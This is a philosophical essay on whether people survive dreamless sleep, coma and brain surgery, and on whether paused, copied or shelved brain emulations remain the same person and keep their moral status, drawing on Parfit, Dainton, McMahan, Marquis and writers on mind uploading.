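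Jeff McMahan holds a stricter version of the phenomenal approach, which allows complete replacement only if it is much slower. His version gives the answer Labukt prefers about fast replacement under anaesthesia, but it also implies that fast replacement would kill you while you were tasting chocolate, even if the taste continued without a break. Someone could instead accept all of Labukt's first impressions and say that you survive fast replacement only while awake, but then dozing off during it would kill you, which is very hard to believe. So any consistent version has to reject at least one of the intuitions that made the approach attractive, and a critic may reasonably ask why we should trust the others.

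### When the capacity itself is lost

In ordinary sleep and anaesthesia, the brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, but some injuries that cause comas may remove it until they heal. If survival requires having this capacity at every moment, as Duncan holds, a person who loses it dies, and a new person comes into existence when the brain recovers.

Labukt concedes that we don't know whether any actual coma works like this. But when a relative wakes from a coma with her mind restored, we decide who she is without first asking which parts of her brain had failed. He tests the point with four imagined operations. In each, you go into hospital to have your tonsils out, the surgeon makes a mistake while you are under anaesthetic, and somebody wakes up on time with a brain made of the same matter in the same arrangement as before. The table shows what three versions of the capacity theory imply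 about each case. Duncan requires an intact capacity. Dainton and Bayne would also accept the second-order capacity of a brain that will repair itself, and Dainton considers accepting a defective capacity that needs only minor repairs.

| Case | Damage and repair | Intact capacity | Second-order capacity | Defective capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsillectomy 1 | A drug makes small changes to the brain, which reverses them by itself | Dies | Survives | Survives |
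| Tonsillectomy 2 | A drug makes small changes, and the surgeon reverses them with a chemical | Dies | Dies | Survives |
| Tonsillectomy 3 | A laser wrecks the part that produces consciousness, and a machine restores it atom for atom | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Tonsillectomy 4 | The surgeon dissolves that part in acid, and a machine rebuilds it from the same particles | Dies | Dies | Dies |

It is hard to accept that the surgeon in Tonsillectomy 1 has killed you and unwittingly created your successor. Dainton and Bayne find that verdict highly implausible in a similar case. It is at least as hard to believe that your survival in Tonsillectomy 2 depends on whether the chemical came from your brain or from a syringe. Labukt also thinks he would survive Tonsillectomy 3. Even Tonsillectomy 4 seems more harmless to him the longer he thinks about it, since it is not obvious why it should matter where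 the particles go while he is unconscious. He accepts that others may not share his reaction.

Duncan anticipates the objection with the example of Aurora, who loses the capacity for consciousness through a brain injury and later recovers it. His theory implies that the woman who wakes is not Aurora. He accepts this, but says that readers who dislike it could amend the theory to allow a break in the chain, as long as the later capacity depended causally on the earlier one or shared enough of its parts. A person's existence could then have gaps, as it does for Hume. The amended theory sensibly implies that the woman who wakes can be Aurora, but it abandons the idea that something essential to consciousness has to be present throughout.

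Loosening the requirement also creates a problem in the other cases. The aliens in The Conspiracy could destroy part of what they took from your brain and repair it with cells from Obama's. The person who woke up would still think that he had been president, and even less of you would be left in him, but if a badly damaged capacity is enough for survival, he would still be you. Labukt thinks the central difficulty is that the approach needs a very undemanding notion of capacity to explain how we survive injuries, but a demanding one to explain why a capacity should be enough for survival.

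Another approach is to drop the capacity requirement and instead require that the same matter produce the experiences before and after. You would then survive all four operations. You would also survive dreamless sleep, during which you would either consist of idle matter or temporarily not exist. But living brains constantly exchange their molecules, and Labukt assumes that most of the matter behind your present experience will have left your brain within a few months, so on this view you would not survive the year. If we also allow slow replacement, aliens could collect the discarded matter and build a second brain from it. The person with the old matter and the person with the gradually renewed brain would then have an equal claim to be you.

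An indivisible soul would avoid these problems, because nobody could replace it bit by bit or dissolve it and put it back together. If the same soul produced the streams of consciousness before and after sleep, the person who woke would be the one who fell asleep. Foster adopted this solution. But few contemporary philosophers believe in souls, and the soul would have to last through the night without any experience, which Descartes thought impossible.

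### Streams that cross the night and selves that don't

Johan Gustafsson proposed in 2011 that the last experience before dreamless sleep and the first one after it could be co-conscious, in Dainton's sense. Someone would experience them together, as if the hours between them had not occurred. If so, a person could survive dreamless sleep through phenomenal continuity, without relying on a capacity for consciousness that is idle during sleep.

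Labukt thinks this is possible but doubts that it happens. Gustafsson's evidence comes from very few people's reports of their own experience, and most people would probably report the opposite. Those reports would not settle the matter either, because people are often confused when they wake and may already have forgotten their last dream. The more serious problem is that if one morning's first experience did not connect to anything from the night before, the proposal would imply that a new person had replaced the previous one and taken over the body, memories and job without anybody noticing.

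Galen Strawson, by contrast, accepts that selves don't survive gaps. He thinks that a self lasts only as long as a single unbroken period of experience, and that such periods are short. According to *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness*, he claims that complete unconsciousness separates his conscious thoughts from one another. On this account, his consciousness appears to flow only because the subject matter carries over from one thought to the next. The paper argues that Strawson misdescribes what he observes, and that his own reports don't support the claim that he is completely unconscious between thoughts.

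Strawson's view makes sleep less special, because the self that woke up this morning was gone long before bedtime, and falling asleep ends only the latest of many selves. Coleman objects that we could then no longer say that whoever wrote the first sentence of a paper also wrote the last, or blame anyone for what they did yesterday. Strawson can reply that "I" sometimes refers to the whole human being, who sleeps, wakes and writes papers, which makes everyday talk true again. But then we praise, blame and make plans for the long-lived human being, and it is unclear why we should care how long the short-lived selves last.

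### Is identity what we should care about?

Parfit argued that identity is not the relation we should worry about. If surgeons transplanted each half of your brain into a different body, and both people who woke up had your memories, character and plans, you could not be identical to both, because they are two people. There also seems to be no reason why you would be one rather than the other, so the psychological criterion implies that you are neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that this possibility has led some philosophers to conclude that memories and intentions are of the utmost importance to us but do not constitute our identity.

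Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He argued that your relation to each of the two people is as close as your relation to yourself tomorrow, and it can hardly become worthless because there are two of them. On his view, your reason to care about a future person is psychological continuity, which usually but not always comes with identity. Gustafsson argues against this view in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* He formulates it as the rule that special concern for how a future person fares is justified if and only if psychological continuity links that person to your present self.

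If Parfit is right, a gap in consciousness matters much less than the bridge problem suggests. The woman who wakes remembers the evening and carries out the plans she made then. That gives her every reason to set an alarm the night before, whether or not some further thing lasts until morning. By the same reasoning, the four tonsillectomies are equally harmless, although the phenomenal theories disagree about who wakes up from them. But accepting Parfit's view means giving up a belief that most of us hold very firmly, that whether I will still exist tomorrow is an important question in its own right and has a definite answer.

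Gottlieb assumes for the sake of argument that the phenomenal criterion is true, and describes the reverse of Parfit's case. John dies, and his stream of consciousness continues in an afterlife. But he has lost his beliefs, desires and memories, cannot form new ones, and has no mental access to his experiences. He is still John by the phenomenal criterion, but Gottlieb argues that he has survived without what matters in survival, because a stream alone does not justify the kind of concern people have for their own future.

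He is surely right that John has lost most of what anyone would want from an afterlife. But Williams's story about tomorrow's torture suggests that something remains, because people fear pain they expect to feel even if they will have lost their memories by then. If John's stream of consciousness could still contain agony, he would seem to have had a reason, while alive, to hope that it would not.

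## Is an emulation the same person after a pause?

Most theories of personal identity imply that people survive sleep, and an emulation that sleeps raises no new problem for them. A pause is a harder case because, while an emulation is paused, operators can move it to other hardware, restore an older version or start two copies, and nobody can do these things to a sleeping person.

Suppose that Anna's emulation runs from Monday morning to Friday evening, when its operators pause it. They have also kept its state from Monday morning. A month later they restart it in one of four ways:

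- *Same machine*: they resume Friday's state on the computer that was running it.
- *New machine*: they copy Friday's state to another computer, resume it there and scrap the old computer.
- *Monday restart*: they load Monday's state onto the old computer in place of Friday's and run that.
- *Double restart*: they resume Friday's state on the old computer and on a new one at once.

The table shows whether the woman who wakes is the same person who was running on Friday evening, according to four theories. Three come from the debate about sleep. The fourth, popular among uploading enthusiasts, holds that a person is a pattern of organisation and that whatever carries the pattern is that person. The answers apply each theory's implications about people to emulations.

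| Theory | Same machine | New machine | Monday restart | Double restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Yes | Yes | No, but she continues Monday's Anna | Neither, though both continue her |
| Dainton's view | Yes | Only if a stream can cross between machines | Probably not | The one on the old computer, or neither |
| Duncan's shared-parts test | Yes, if the state stays loaded | No | Only if the computer never loses the capacity for consciousness | The one on the old computer |
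| People are their patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the week's changes | Both |

All four theories allow Anna to survive a pause on the same machine. Her memories and plans on Friday cause the ones she has next month, and the pattern is unchanged. A thought half finished on Friday will continue when she resumes, so her capacities for experience before and after the pause could contribute to one stream, as Dainton requires. She also passes Duncan's test, but only if her state remains in working memory, because the parts of a paused computer then stay the same. If the operators save her state to disk and switch the computer off, her capacity for experience disappears until someone reloads the file, and by Duncan's test a different person then wakes on the same computer.

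Moving to a new machine doesn't change Anna's pattern and makes little difference to her psychological continuity. Some psychological theorists require continuity to have its normal cause, which in people is a brain that goes on existing, but copying is normal for software. By contrast, Duncan's test implies that Anna does not survive the move, because the two computers share no parts. If we adopt the amendment he suggests for people who lose and regain the capacity for consciousness, causal dependence might be enough, and Anna could survive.

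Dainton's view is harder to apply here. Moving to the new machine looks like suddenly replacing all the relevant neurons, which nobody survives on his view. But if functionalists are right that experience can continue when the next step runs on another computer, a single experience of a note of birdsong could begin on the old machine and end on the new one. That would be the kind of link Dainton requires, though Anna's own report could not establish that it had occurred.

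After the restart from Monday's saved state, Anna remembers nothing of the week. Psychological theorists would not normally worry about a week's amnesia, because the rest of a patient's memories and character last through it. But none of the restarted Anna's memories or character come from Friday's Anna. She is a second continuation of Monday's Anna, and the Anna who lived through the week has no continuation. If the theory also forbids a person to have two continuations, even at different times, then a decision next month to restart Monday's state could determine whether Tuesday's Anna had been Monday's Anna, which is hard to believe.

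Suppose instead that the operators edit Friday's state, undoing the week's changes one by one until it matches Monday's exactly. Much of the edited file is carried over from Friday, so Anna has arguably survived with amnesia. But the computer now holds exactly what it would have held after the Monday restart. Anyone who thinks personal identity requires causal links must say that two identical emulations are different people because of how the operators produced them.

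Dainton does not require Anna to keep her memories, but reloading Monday's state also replaces her present experience, so nothing she felt on Friday could continue into the first moment after the restart. Duncan's answer depends on how the operators reload the state. If they clear the computer's memory first, the capacity for consciousness lapses. If they change only the values that differ, it may never lapse, and the woman who wakes would be Friday's Anna although she remembers none of the week. The pattern view has to tolerate some change, since everybody's pattern changes constantly, and five days of change is not much.

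The double restart produces two women who both remember Friday evening. As in Parfit's case of the divided brain, psychological continuity gives no reason to choose between them, so neither is Anna. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, discusses a man called Dave whose brain remains intact after technicians upload him. We naturally think that the biological Dave is the original and keeps his possessions and friends. Duncan would similarly prefer the Anna on the old computer. But if the operators had scrapped that computer and used two new ones, he would have no such reason to prefer either woman. Duncan suspects that the unity of consciousness makes it impossible for one person to split into two. Operators could still run two copies of an emulation, so this would imply that at most one copy is Anna.

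Keith Wiley favours a theory of "branching identity", on which a person can continue along two branches. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023), he argues against the common view that only the person in the original body continues. On the pattern view, too, both women are Anna, at least until different experiences make their patterns diverge. Against the pattern view, Chalmers argues that having the same organisation is not enough to be the same person. If he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, and someone killed him and spared the twin, he would be dead. A pattern theorist could reply that nobody made the twin by copying Chalmers, but that reply makes identity depend on causal history, which brings the view close to psychological continuity.

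The animal criterion, or *animalism*, does not readily apply to any of these cases because an emulation is not an animal. If the criterion covered every possible person, Anna's emulation could not last from one moment to the next even while running. It makes more sense to treat animalism as a theory about beings like us. An animalist can then say confidently that the human Anna did not move into a computer when technicians scanned her brain, but needs another theory to decide whether the emulation survives a pause.

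### A second or a century

The length of the pause has not affected any of these answers. Suppose the same machine is paused once for a second and once for a century, and nothing in it changes during either pause. The saved state can cause Anna's later memories and plans equally well after either one. Her pattern is the same, and her capacity for experience could still continue Friday's stream. A century gives Duncan many more moments to compare, but if nothing changes between them, the chain is just as strong.

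A century-long pause may seem more dangerous because, in that time, files usually decay, computers wear out, and operators make copies of copies. Any of these might damage Anna's memories or replace the parts that Duncan cares about. The emulation would also wake to find Anna's friends dead, but that would be a misfortune for Anna only if the emulation was still her.

During a one-second pause, the operators could move Anna to another computer, erase her memories or start a second copy, while a century-long pause might involve none of these. By Duncan's test, one second in transit between two computers would end her life, but a hundred years paused on the original computer would not.

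If an emulation survives a short pause, it is hard to see why it would not survive a long one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, give an argument about distance and speed that also works for pauses. If a pause of a second is safe and a pause of a century is not, there must be either a sharp limit or a range in which survival fades. With a sharp limit, Anna might survive a pause of exactly three years but not one a moment longer. If survival fades, some pauses would produce a woman who was 70 percent Anna and 30 percent somebody new. Neither seems plausible when the emulation wakes in exactly the same state every time.

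A critic may answer that there is no sharp line between a heap of sand and a few grains either, but they still differ. Wiley and Koene reply that everybody already agrees that the heap and the few grains differ, whereas the dispute here is about whether the extremes differ at all. That reply is fair as long as nobody has an independent reason to think a long pause is fatal, and none of the four theories provides one.

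### Does Anna exist during the pause?

If the woman who wakes is Anna, she may have existed throughout the month, as a dreamless sleeper exists all night. Dainton and Duncan can say this if the state stays loaded, because the capacity for consciousness then persists. A pattern theorist can say it even if only a file remains, but then a printout of the file in a vault would seem to be Anna too. Or she may have stopped existing on Friday and started again a month later. Philosophers call this *intermittent existence*, and Hume was willing to accept something like it for himself in sound sleep.

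Locke held in his *Essay* that one thing cannot have two beginnings, which seems to rule out intermittent existence. By this principle, if Anna's emulation began to exist on Monday, whoever begins to exist next month must be somebody else. The principle has some appeal because once a thing has completely ceased to exist, it is hard to say what could make a later thing the same one rather than an exact replacement.

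The usual counterexample to Locke's principle is a watch. A watchmaker takes it apart to clean it, leaves the parts on a bench for a week, and puts them back together. The owner gets her own watch back, though for a week there seemed to be only watch parts. A defender of the principle can say that the watch existed all week in pieces, which stretches the idea of a watch, or that the owner received a new watch made from old parts, which conflicts with the ordinary view that she got the same one back. It seems at least as reasonable to say that the watch went out of existence and came back, and that resuming existence is not the same as beginning to exist a second time.

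But the watch has the same parts before and after, so it best fits the case where the operators switch a computer off and later reload Anna's file on the same computer. A watchmaker who copied the design in new metal would not have returned the owner's watch. A game of chess is a closer comparison for loading the file on a new machine. Two players can write down the position on Friday, put the pieces away and finish the game a month later on another board. It is the same game, and it hardly matters whether we say it existed in between. If they went back to Monday's position, they would be playing a second game with the same opening. If they continued Friday's position on two boards, they would have two games with a shared past.

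Conscious Entities' *Mind Uploading*, a blog post replying to Wiley and Koene, uses a similar comparison to make the opposite point. It likens a person to one particular playing of a computer game. An exact reproduction of that game at a later time would be a twin of the person. Gradual replacement avoids this problem because the artificial neurons join a process already under way.

Whether a pause ends the process depends on what the process needs in order to continue. If it needs unbroken activity, a pause would end Anna's life. But the delays between computing steps might end it too, and a computer that shared its processor with another program could end many lives in a day. If each state only has to lead to the next, a pause suspends the process without ending it. This second requirement is easier to believe, and it still distinguishes resuming Anna from replaying her, since the replay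 starts from an old state and makes no use of what happened afterwards.

### What writers on uploading say about interruption

The literature on uploading is mostly about how to get from a brain to a computer, and interruption comes up because only some methods involve it. In *scan-and-copy*, technicians preserve the brain, slice and scan it, and later start a copy. In *gradual replacement*, tiny devices replace the neurons a few at a time, and the person can stay awake. Many people think they would survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, often because only gradual replacement seems to keep a single stream of consciousness going.

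Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest method. In his strongest case for it, the brain stays active throughout, so consciousness continues from the first replacement to the last. But he does not treat every interruption as a threat. If future doctors revived a frozen brain, he writes, it would be natural to compare the patient to someone waking from a long coma.

In a longer version of the same discussion, Chalmers compares uploading with sleep. He considers the possibility that there is no deep fact about whether we survive, only biological, causal and psychological links to future people. Uploading would then be much like waking up, because both preserve causal links and psychological similarity. Uploading breaks the biological link, but he thinks this would make it at worst slightly less valuable than waking. The comparison is even closer for a paused emulation, which has no biological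 link to lose. He also mentions a view on which we survive in the deep sense only as long as one stream of consciousness lasts. On this view, a pause would end an emulation's survival in the deep sense, just as dreamless sleep would end ours. He does not endorse the view, but is not wholly unsympathetic to it.

Wiley and Koene argue that scan-and-copy and gradual replacement either both preserve the person or both fail to. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the atom. They then consider an intermediate case in which devices replace all the neurons at the same instant. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, since the new brain is in the old one's place instead of across the room. But even a device beside a neuron is 10 to 100 microns away from it, so gradual replacement also moves the brain's functions through space.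 They see no reason why a person would survive a move of microns but not one of metres.

Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even the gradual method is not very slow, since the devices would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days. Wiley and Koene again find no plausible speed at which the person would stop surviving. They call the claim that only the slower method preserves a stream of consciousness speculative, because no one could tell by measuring the finished brain whether the stream had broken. They conclude that we would survive both methods or neither.

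Part of this argument is weak. Wiley and Koene add up the tiny distances for all the neurons and get hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, to make a few metres across a room look trivial. But if everyone in a crowd takes one step, the crowd has moved only one step. A more serious problem is that two processes can have the same product and still differ in what they preserve. A perfect forgery of a painting is not the original, even if no test could tell them apart. Chalmers notes that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is plausibly the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) defends the position that Wiley and Koene attack, arguing that it can be rational to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy.

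A selective optimist need not fear pauses. If gradual replacement is safe because old and new parts work side by side, Anna should worry about moving to a new machine but not about a pause on the same one. If it is safe because experience never stops, she should worry about both, and about dreamless sleep too.

In Carboncopies' *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley argues against basing personal identity on a stream of consciousness. He points out that some medical cases ought to destroy a patient's stream, yet we still treat the patient as the same person afterwards. Surgery on a deeply cooled brain seems to be such a case. He proposes to define a person's identity by the memories they have in the *specious present*, the short stretch of time we experience as now. This definition requires no link between one time and another, so a pause could not disrupt identity. But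 without such a link, it is hard to explain why Anna should care on Friday about one future woman in particular, when several might have her memories.

Philosophers who are more pessimistic about uploading also tend to object to something other than interruption. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a person who moved from a brain to a computer would have to jump there without passing through the places in between. Wiley and Koene quote this objection and reply that minds have no location. Either way, Anna does not move when she resumes on the same machine, so the objection could apply only to a move between computers.

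Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that an upload would capture enough of the person. Many enthusiasts hope to copy only the connectome, the wiring diagram of the brain's nerve cells. But chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how a neuron behaves, or silence a whole circuit, without changing the wiring, and drugs can make someone calm or excited in the same way. An upload based on the wiring alone might therefore be sluggish even if the original was energetic. It might also have no experiences, if consciousness depends on the brain's biology.

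These are reasons to worry about how technicians made Anna's emulation. If they left out her energy, she lacked it on Monday and will still lack it after the pause. Mandelbaum's point matters for pausing only because the saved state has to include everything that affects how the emulation behaves. If the software modelled serotonin levels but the operators didn't save them, Anna might wake in a different mood.

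### The risk of the upload and the risk of the pause

Let *u* be the probability that the human Anna survived her upload, and *p* the probability that an emulation survives a pause. The probability that the human Anna is the one who wakes next month is *u* × *p*. If *u* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.95, that comes to 0.38. But the emulation already exists on Friday evening, so the probability that she will be the one who wakes is 0.95, even if the upload killed the human Anna and created somebody new.

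Repeated pauses need not make it more doubtful that an emulation is still the same person. If we are unsure only because we don't know which theory of identity is true, then the person survives either every pause of the same kind or none of them, so we should be no less sure after a hundred pauses than after one. The risk of technical faults, however, accumulates. If each pause carries an independent 1 percent risk of ruining the saved state, the chance of getting through a hundred pauses is about 37 percent.

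In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, is survival or death. About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27 percent towards survival. These figures do not measure opinion about pausing. Some philosophers may have answered "death" because they think no computer can be conscious, and others because they are animalists. A philosopher who thinks that every upload is a new person may still expect that person to survive being switched off for a weekend. Some who answered "survival" may have imagined a gradual upload with no interruption, so their answer does not show that they think pauses are harmless.

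The earlier PhilPapers survey, from 2009, shows how much such answers depend on the respondent's theory of identity. According to Chalmers, it included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, but none about uploading. Of the 931 philosophers, 38 percent favoured survival and 31 percent death. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67 percent favoured survival, compared with 12 percent of those with a biological view. A pause on the same machine would probably not divide the two groups in this way, since it involves neither new matter nor the loss of a living body.

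## Does a being keep its moral status while it is not conscious?

Most people think that killing a woman in dreamless sleep is just as wrong as killing her while she is awake. She would feel nothing, so the wrong can't lie in what she experiences. If she had moral status only while having experiences, it is hard to see how the killing could wrong her. Philosophers who write about killing therefore have to explain why it is wrong to kill someone who is asleep, and we can apply their explanations to an emulation that its operators have stopped.

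Some wrongs against a sleeper are easy to explain. If someone poisons her and she wakes up ill, the illness explains the wrong, even if she had no moral status while she slept. We can wrong people who don't exist yet in the same way, by burying a bomb that goes off in two hundred years. Anyone who tampers with the saved state of Anna's emulation so that she wakes in pain also wrongs her, whatever her status was while she was stopped. The wrong of killing a sleeper is harder to explain because she has no later experiences that could be made worse.

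The effects on other people don't explain why killing a sleeper is wrong either. If the law allowed it, everyone would be afraid to go to bed, and the victims' families would grieve. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar harm. If a community had relied for generations on a "digital elder", an AI that holds its history and traditions, deleting the AI would hurt the community whether or not the AI could feel pain. But someone who secretly kills a sleeping hermit whom nobody will miss still seriously wrongs the hermit.

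We assume, as before, that a running emulation can be conscious. If it could not, switching it off would wrong nobody, even when it was awake. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* concludes that switching off any AI wrongs nobody, however convincingly it pleads for its existence.

### What protects a patient in a reversible coma?

Suppose a man is in a coma and experiences nothing. Nobody can wake him now, but he will recover fully in nine months if the hospital looks after him. Killing him seems as wrong as killing someone who is asleep. Cases like his are prominent in the abortion debate, because a fetus may also be unconscious now and conscious later. Several of the best-known accounts of why killing is wrong come from that debate.

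Michael Tooley argued in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that a right to something depends on being able to want it. To want to go on living, a being must have the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences, so only beings with that concept have a right to life. The unconscious patient does not consciously want anything, so Tooley added that people keep the right if they would want to live were they not temporarily unconscious. This gives the right answer about the patient, but it looks like an exception added to get that answer. In later work, Tooley required only that the individual have the concept of a continuing self at some time, not necessarily the present.

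David Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* (2003) offers a less artificial solution. Boonin points out that we still have most of our desires when we aren't thinking about them. A man absorbed in a crossword still wants to live, and so does a man in a coma, as long as his brain preserves the desire. Boonin also counts what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly, so someone who is temporarily depressed is still protected. A fetus that has never been conscious has no desires of either kind.

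A harder version of the coma case separates these accounts from their rivals. Suppose the illness has also destroyed all the patient's memories, plans and attachments. He will wake in nine months with a healthy brain and have to learn everything again, but he will probably enjoy his life. On Boonin's account, he has no desire that killing him would frustrate. Tooley might accept that result, since he thought that reprogramming an adult's brain with new memories and a new personality would destroy a person even if the body survived. Many people would still be horrified if the hospital killed the patient.

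Don Marquis can explain their reaction. In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), he argued that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would otherwise have made up the rest of their life. The patient has such a future whatever his brain contains now, as long as he is the one who will wake up. Most fetuses have one too, so the account implies that most abortions are wrong. Marquis intended that conclusion, but many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject the account.

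Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) takes a middle position. McMahan argues that how much an individual now has at stake in their future depends both on how good the future would be and on how closely they are connected to the person who will live it, through memory, character and intention. He calls this stake a time-relative interest. As a rough formula:

strength of interest = value of the future × strength of the connection.

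For illustration, if forty good years lie ahead and the connection is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the interest is worth 36 years. If the illness has erased nearly everything and the connection is 0.1, the interest is worth only 4. McMahan supports the idea by imagining a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her a long and happy life but erase her memories and radically change her personality. Many people think she could reasonably refuse it, although Marquis's account seems to imply that losing the longer future would be worse. McMahan does not apply the formula to every killing, because he thinks persons are also owed respect, which makes killing one person as wrong as killing another, however much future each would lose.

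A fourth answer is that the sleeper matters because she still has the capacity for consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) similarly defines a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. But an injury might remove the patient's capacity until his brain heals, and on this view he would have no moral status for those nine months. *The Terminus of the Self*, an article on the definition of death, avoids this result by counting only an irreversible loss of the capacity as death. It also agrees with Gervais that a person's mental life must be conscious but is "not necessarily continuous".

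Surgery on a cooled brain suggests that this amendment is right. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a hypothetical patient whose doctor tells him that his neurons will stop communicating for an hour at 10 °C, and that he should "reboot" when the surgeons rewarm him. If the surgeons went home during that hour and left him cold, we would say that they had killed him. The fact that his brain had no working capacity for consciousness when they left would be a poor defence. But if we protect people because they can recover that capacity, we rely partly on their future, as Marquis does.

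The capacity for consciousness also seems too common to fully explain why killing is wrong, since mice presumably have it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that persons deserve more than they would if they were merely sentient. The capacity may therefore be enough to make a sleeper matter, while her desires, her plans and the future she would have had explain why killing her is so serious. An ordinary sleeper has all of these, so we can't tell from her case alone which of them counts.

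### Three saved states

An emulation's operators can separate what sleep keeps together. Consider three cases:

- *Paused*: Anna's emulation is loaded on its machine, and the operators will resume it on Monday.
- *Shelved*: the operators have moved Anna's state to a disk and will never run it again.
- *Never run*: the disk holds a state prepared from a brain scan, and nobody has ever run it.

The table applies the accounts to these cases, although they were all written with living beings in mind.

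| Account | Paused | Shelved | Never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooley's later version | Protected | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
| Boonin | Protected | Protected if a file can hold desires | Disputed |
| Marquis | Protected | Depends on why it has no future | Protected only if somebody already exists to lose the future |
| McMahan | Strong interest in resuming | Strong interest if Anna still exists | Probably nobody to have an interest |
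| Capacity for consciousness | Protected | Not protected unless the capacity can lapse and return | Not protected |

On all the accounts, the paused emulation keeps its moral status. Anna wanted to go on living when the operators stopped her, her state preserves that desire, she has a future that begins on Monday, and her machine can produce experience as soon as someone restarts it. It is very hard to deny that she keeps her moral status if the reversibly comatose patient keeps his.

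The shelved state is more difficult for Marquis. If nobody will ever run the file, Anna apparently has no future to lose by its deletion, which would mean the operators could remove her protection simply by deciding never to resume her. A nurse who had resolved to stop feeding the comatose patient could not excuse smothering him by saying that he had no future anyway. We should therefore ask what future Anna would have if the people responsible for her did what they ought to do. If no suitable computer will ever exist again, she has already lost her future, and deleting the file does not change that. If the operators merely find it inconvenient to run her, she still has a future that they are withholding.

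Accounts that base moral status on existing desires may exclude an emulation file that has never been run. The file may contain patterns that would make the emulation want to live once it was running, but the emulation has never wanted anything. The desires behind those patterns belonged to the person whose brain was scanned, who may be alive and content without an emulation. Boonin can exclude the file by requiring that a desire belong to someone who has already been conscious. But the file could be identical to Anna's shelved state. If desires consist only of what the brain or file stores, then either both files contain a desire to live or neither does.

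Some files would not even preserve one particular person's desires. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, whose developers set her starting state by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her first states are so disordered that Bradley and Saad think it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. If the developers deleted her starting state before running it, they would not frustrate any existing desire to live, whether hers or a volunteer's.

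Tooley would also deny that a being matters simply because it could become a person. He imagined a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat with a mind like ours. He thought nobody was obliged to inject the kitten, and that it would not be seriously wrong to stop the process before the new mind had developed. A critic can object that the kitten lacks the mental organisation of a person, whereas the file already contains it. That difference affects how close the file is to being a person, but it doesn't mean that there is someone who would miss out on life if the file were never run.

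On Marquis's account, it is hard to identify who loses a future when operators delete a file that has never been run. They could load the file on a thousand machines and start a thousand different lives, and until they do, nothing singles out one of these lives as the one that deletion would prevent. The shelved state could also start a thousand lives, but in that case there was an earlier Anna who hoped to continue. On most of these accounts, deleting a never-run file is more like deciding not to have a child than like killing someone.

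This may not be true if the scan destroyed the donor's brain. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg compared that procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Suppose the human Anna agreed to it because she expected to wake as an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that emulation can be a way to survive, much as people survive a coma. If they are right, the file that nobody has run is all that remains of a woman who could still wake up, and deleting it takes away her future.

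Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. This principle would give the two emulations equal status once both files are running. It does not settle how the files should be treated before then, because neither is having any experience.

### Pausing and delaying

Sandberg told Live Science that he once turned off his computer at work and realised he was also deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he was killing something, but reflected that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was squashing underfoot. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral questions that more complex software would raise. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, which announced the paper, includes among them when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive"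 an emulation. The answer depends a good deal on whether stopping an emulation means pausing it, delaying its return, deleting it or restoring an earlier state.

A pause takes no experience away from Anna if she resumes exactly where she stopped and has as much running time left as before. But she can still miss things in the outside world, such as a friend's funeral during a week's pause, or most of her daughter's childhood during a fifteen-year one. Her consent normally makes a pause acceptable, as it does with an anaesthetic. The operators wrong her if they pause her after she refused, even if they keep their promise to resume her, just as an anaesthetist would wrong a stranger by secretly putting him to sleep for an hour, even if he woke up unharmed.

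Pausing a being without its consent may sometimes be justified. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that even if US law recognised future AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence, it could still require an off-switch that suspends such a system and keeps its state, because suspension is reversible and leaves the system's prospects of continued existence intact. They compare suspension to quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. A switch that destroyed the system would be much harder to justify.

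The comparison with detention is imperfect, because a prisoner lives through the months that the state takes from him, whereas Anna can still live hers later. But Anna can't object while she is stopped, as a prisoner could by writing to a lawyer. Alexander and Simon propose regular reviews of whether a suspension is still needed for safety. Someone else would have to speak for Anna at those reviews.

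Delaying Anna's return puts the rest of her life at risk. Suppose the operators have promised to resume her on Monday but decide each day to wait another day. Each postponement does her little harm, but if they never resume her, she loses the rest of her life, just as if they had deleted her. A long delay also exposes her file to accidents. If the archive has a 2 percent chance of losing the file each year, it has only about a 55 percent chance of surviving thirty years. A promise to resume her therefore protects her much better if it comes with a date and money for the hardware.

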